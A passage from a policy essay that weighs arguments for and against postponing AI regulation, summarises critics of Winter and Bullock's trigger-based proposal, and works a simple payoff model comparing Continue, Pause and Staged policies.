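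People who favor postponing restrictions argue that governments predict technology badly, that rules are hard to remove, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The first reason is strong. The second also supports restricting AI early, because a dangerous AI system may be harder to remove than a law. The third is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would have survived to observe a technology that caused it.

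Critics disagree about whether the proposal postpones too much or too little. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that governments often do best to wait and see where problems arise when technology outpaces the law. Libertarians may also fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. On the other side, an article in Lawfare accepts that uniform federal rules are usually better than varied state ones, but objects to waiting for them on AI safety. In a shorter version of the proposal, Bullock (2026) concedes that people who are confident in strict regulation will think it doesn't go far enough, though he expects them to prefer it to the status quo.

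One reader of that version pointed out that deciding when to use the new powers is harder than creating them. Winter and Bullock favor rules that take effect once a specified condition is met, but they accept that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Another reader noted that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff that outlasts an administration.

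In the three-policy example, the proposal amounts to Continue plus the option to switch to Pause. As an added illustration, suppose preparation costs nothing and, when AI is dangerous, the government notices and switches in time in a share d of cases, which brings the payoff back to 100. The policy is then worth 130 − 130p + 100pd. If d is 60%, it meets the minimum of 95 at every p up to 50%, as Pause does, and the minimum of 105 up to 36%, further than Staged does. If d is 30%, it matches Staged at the higher minimum and does worse than Staged at the lower one.
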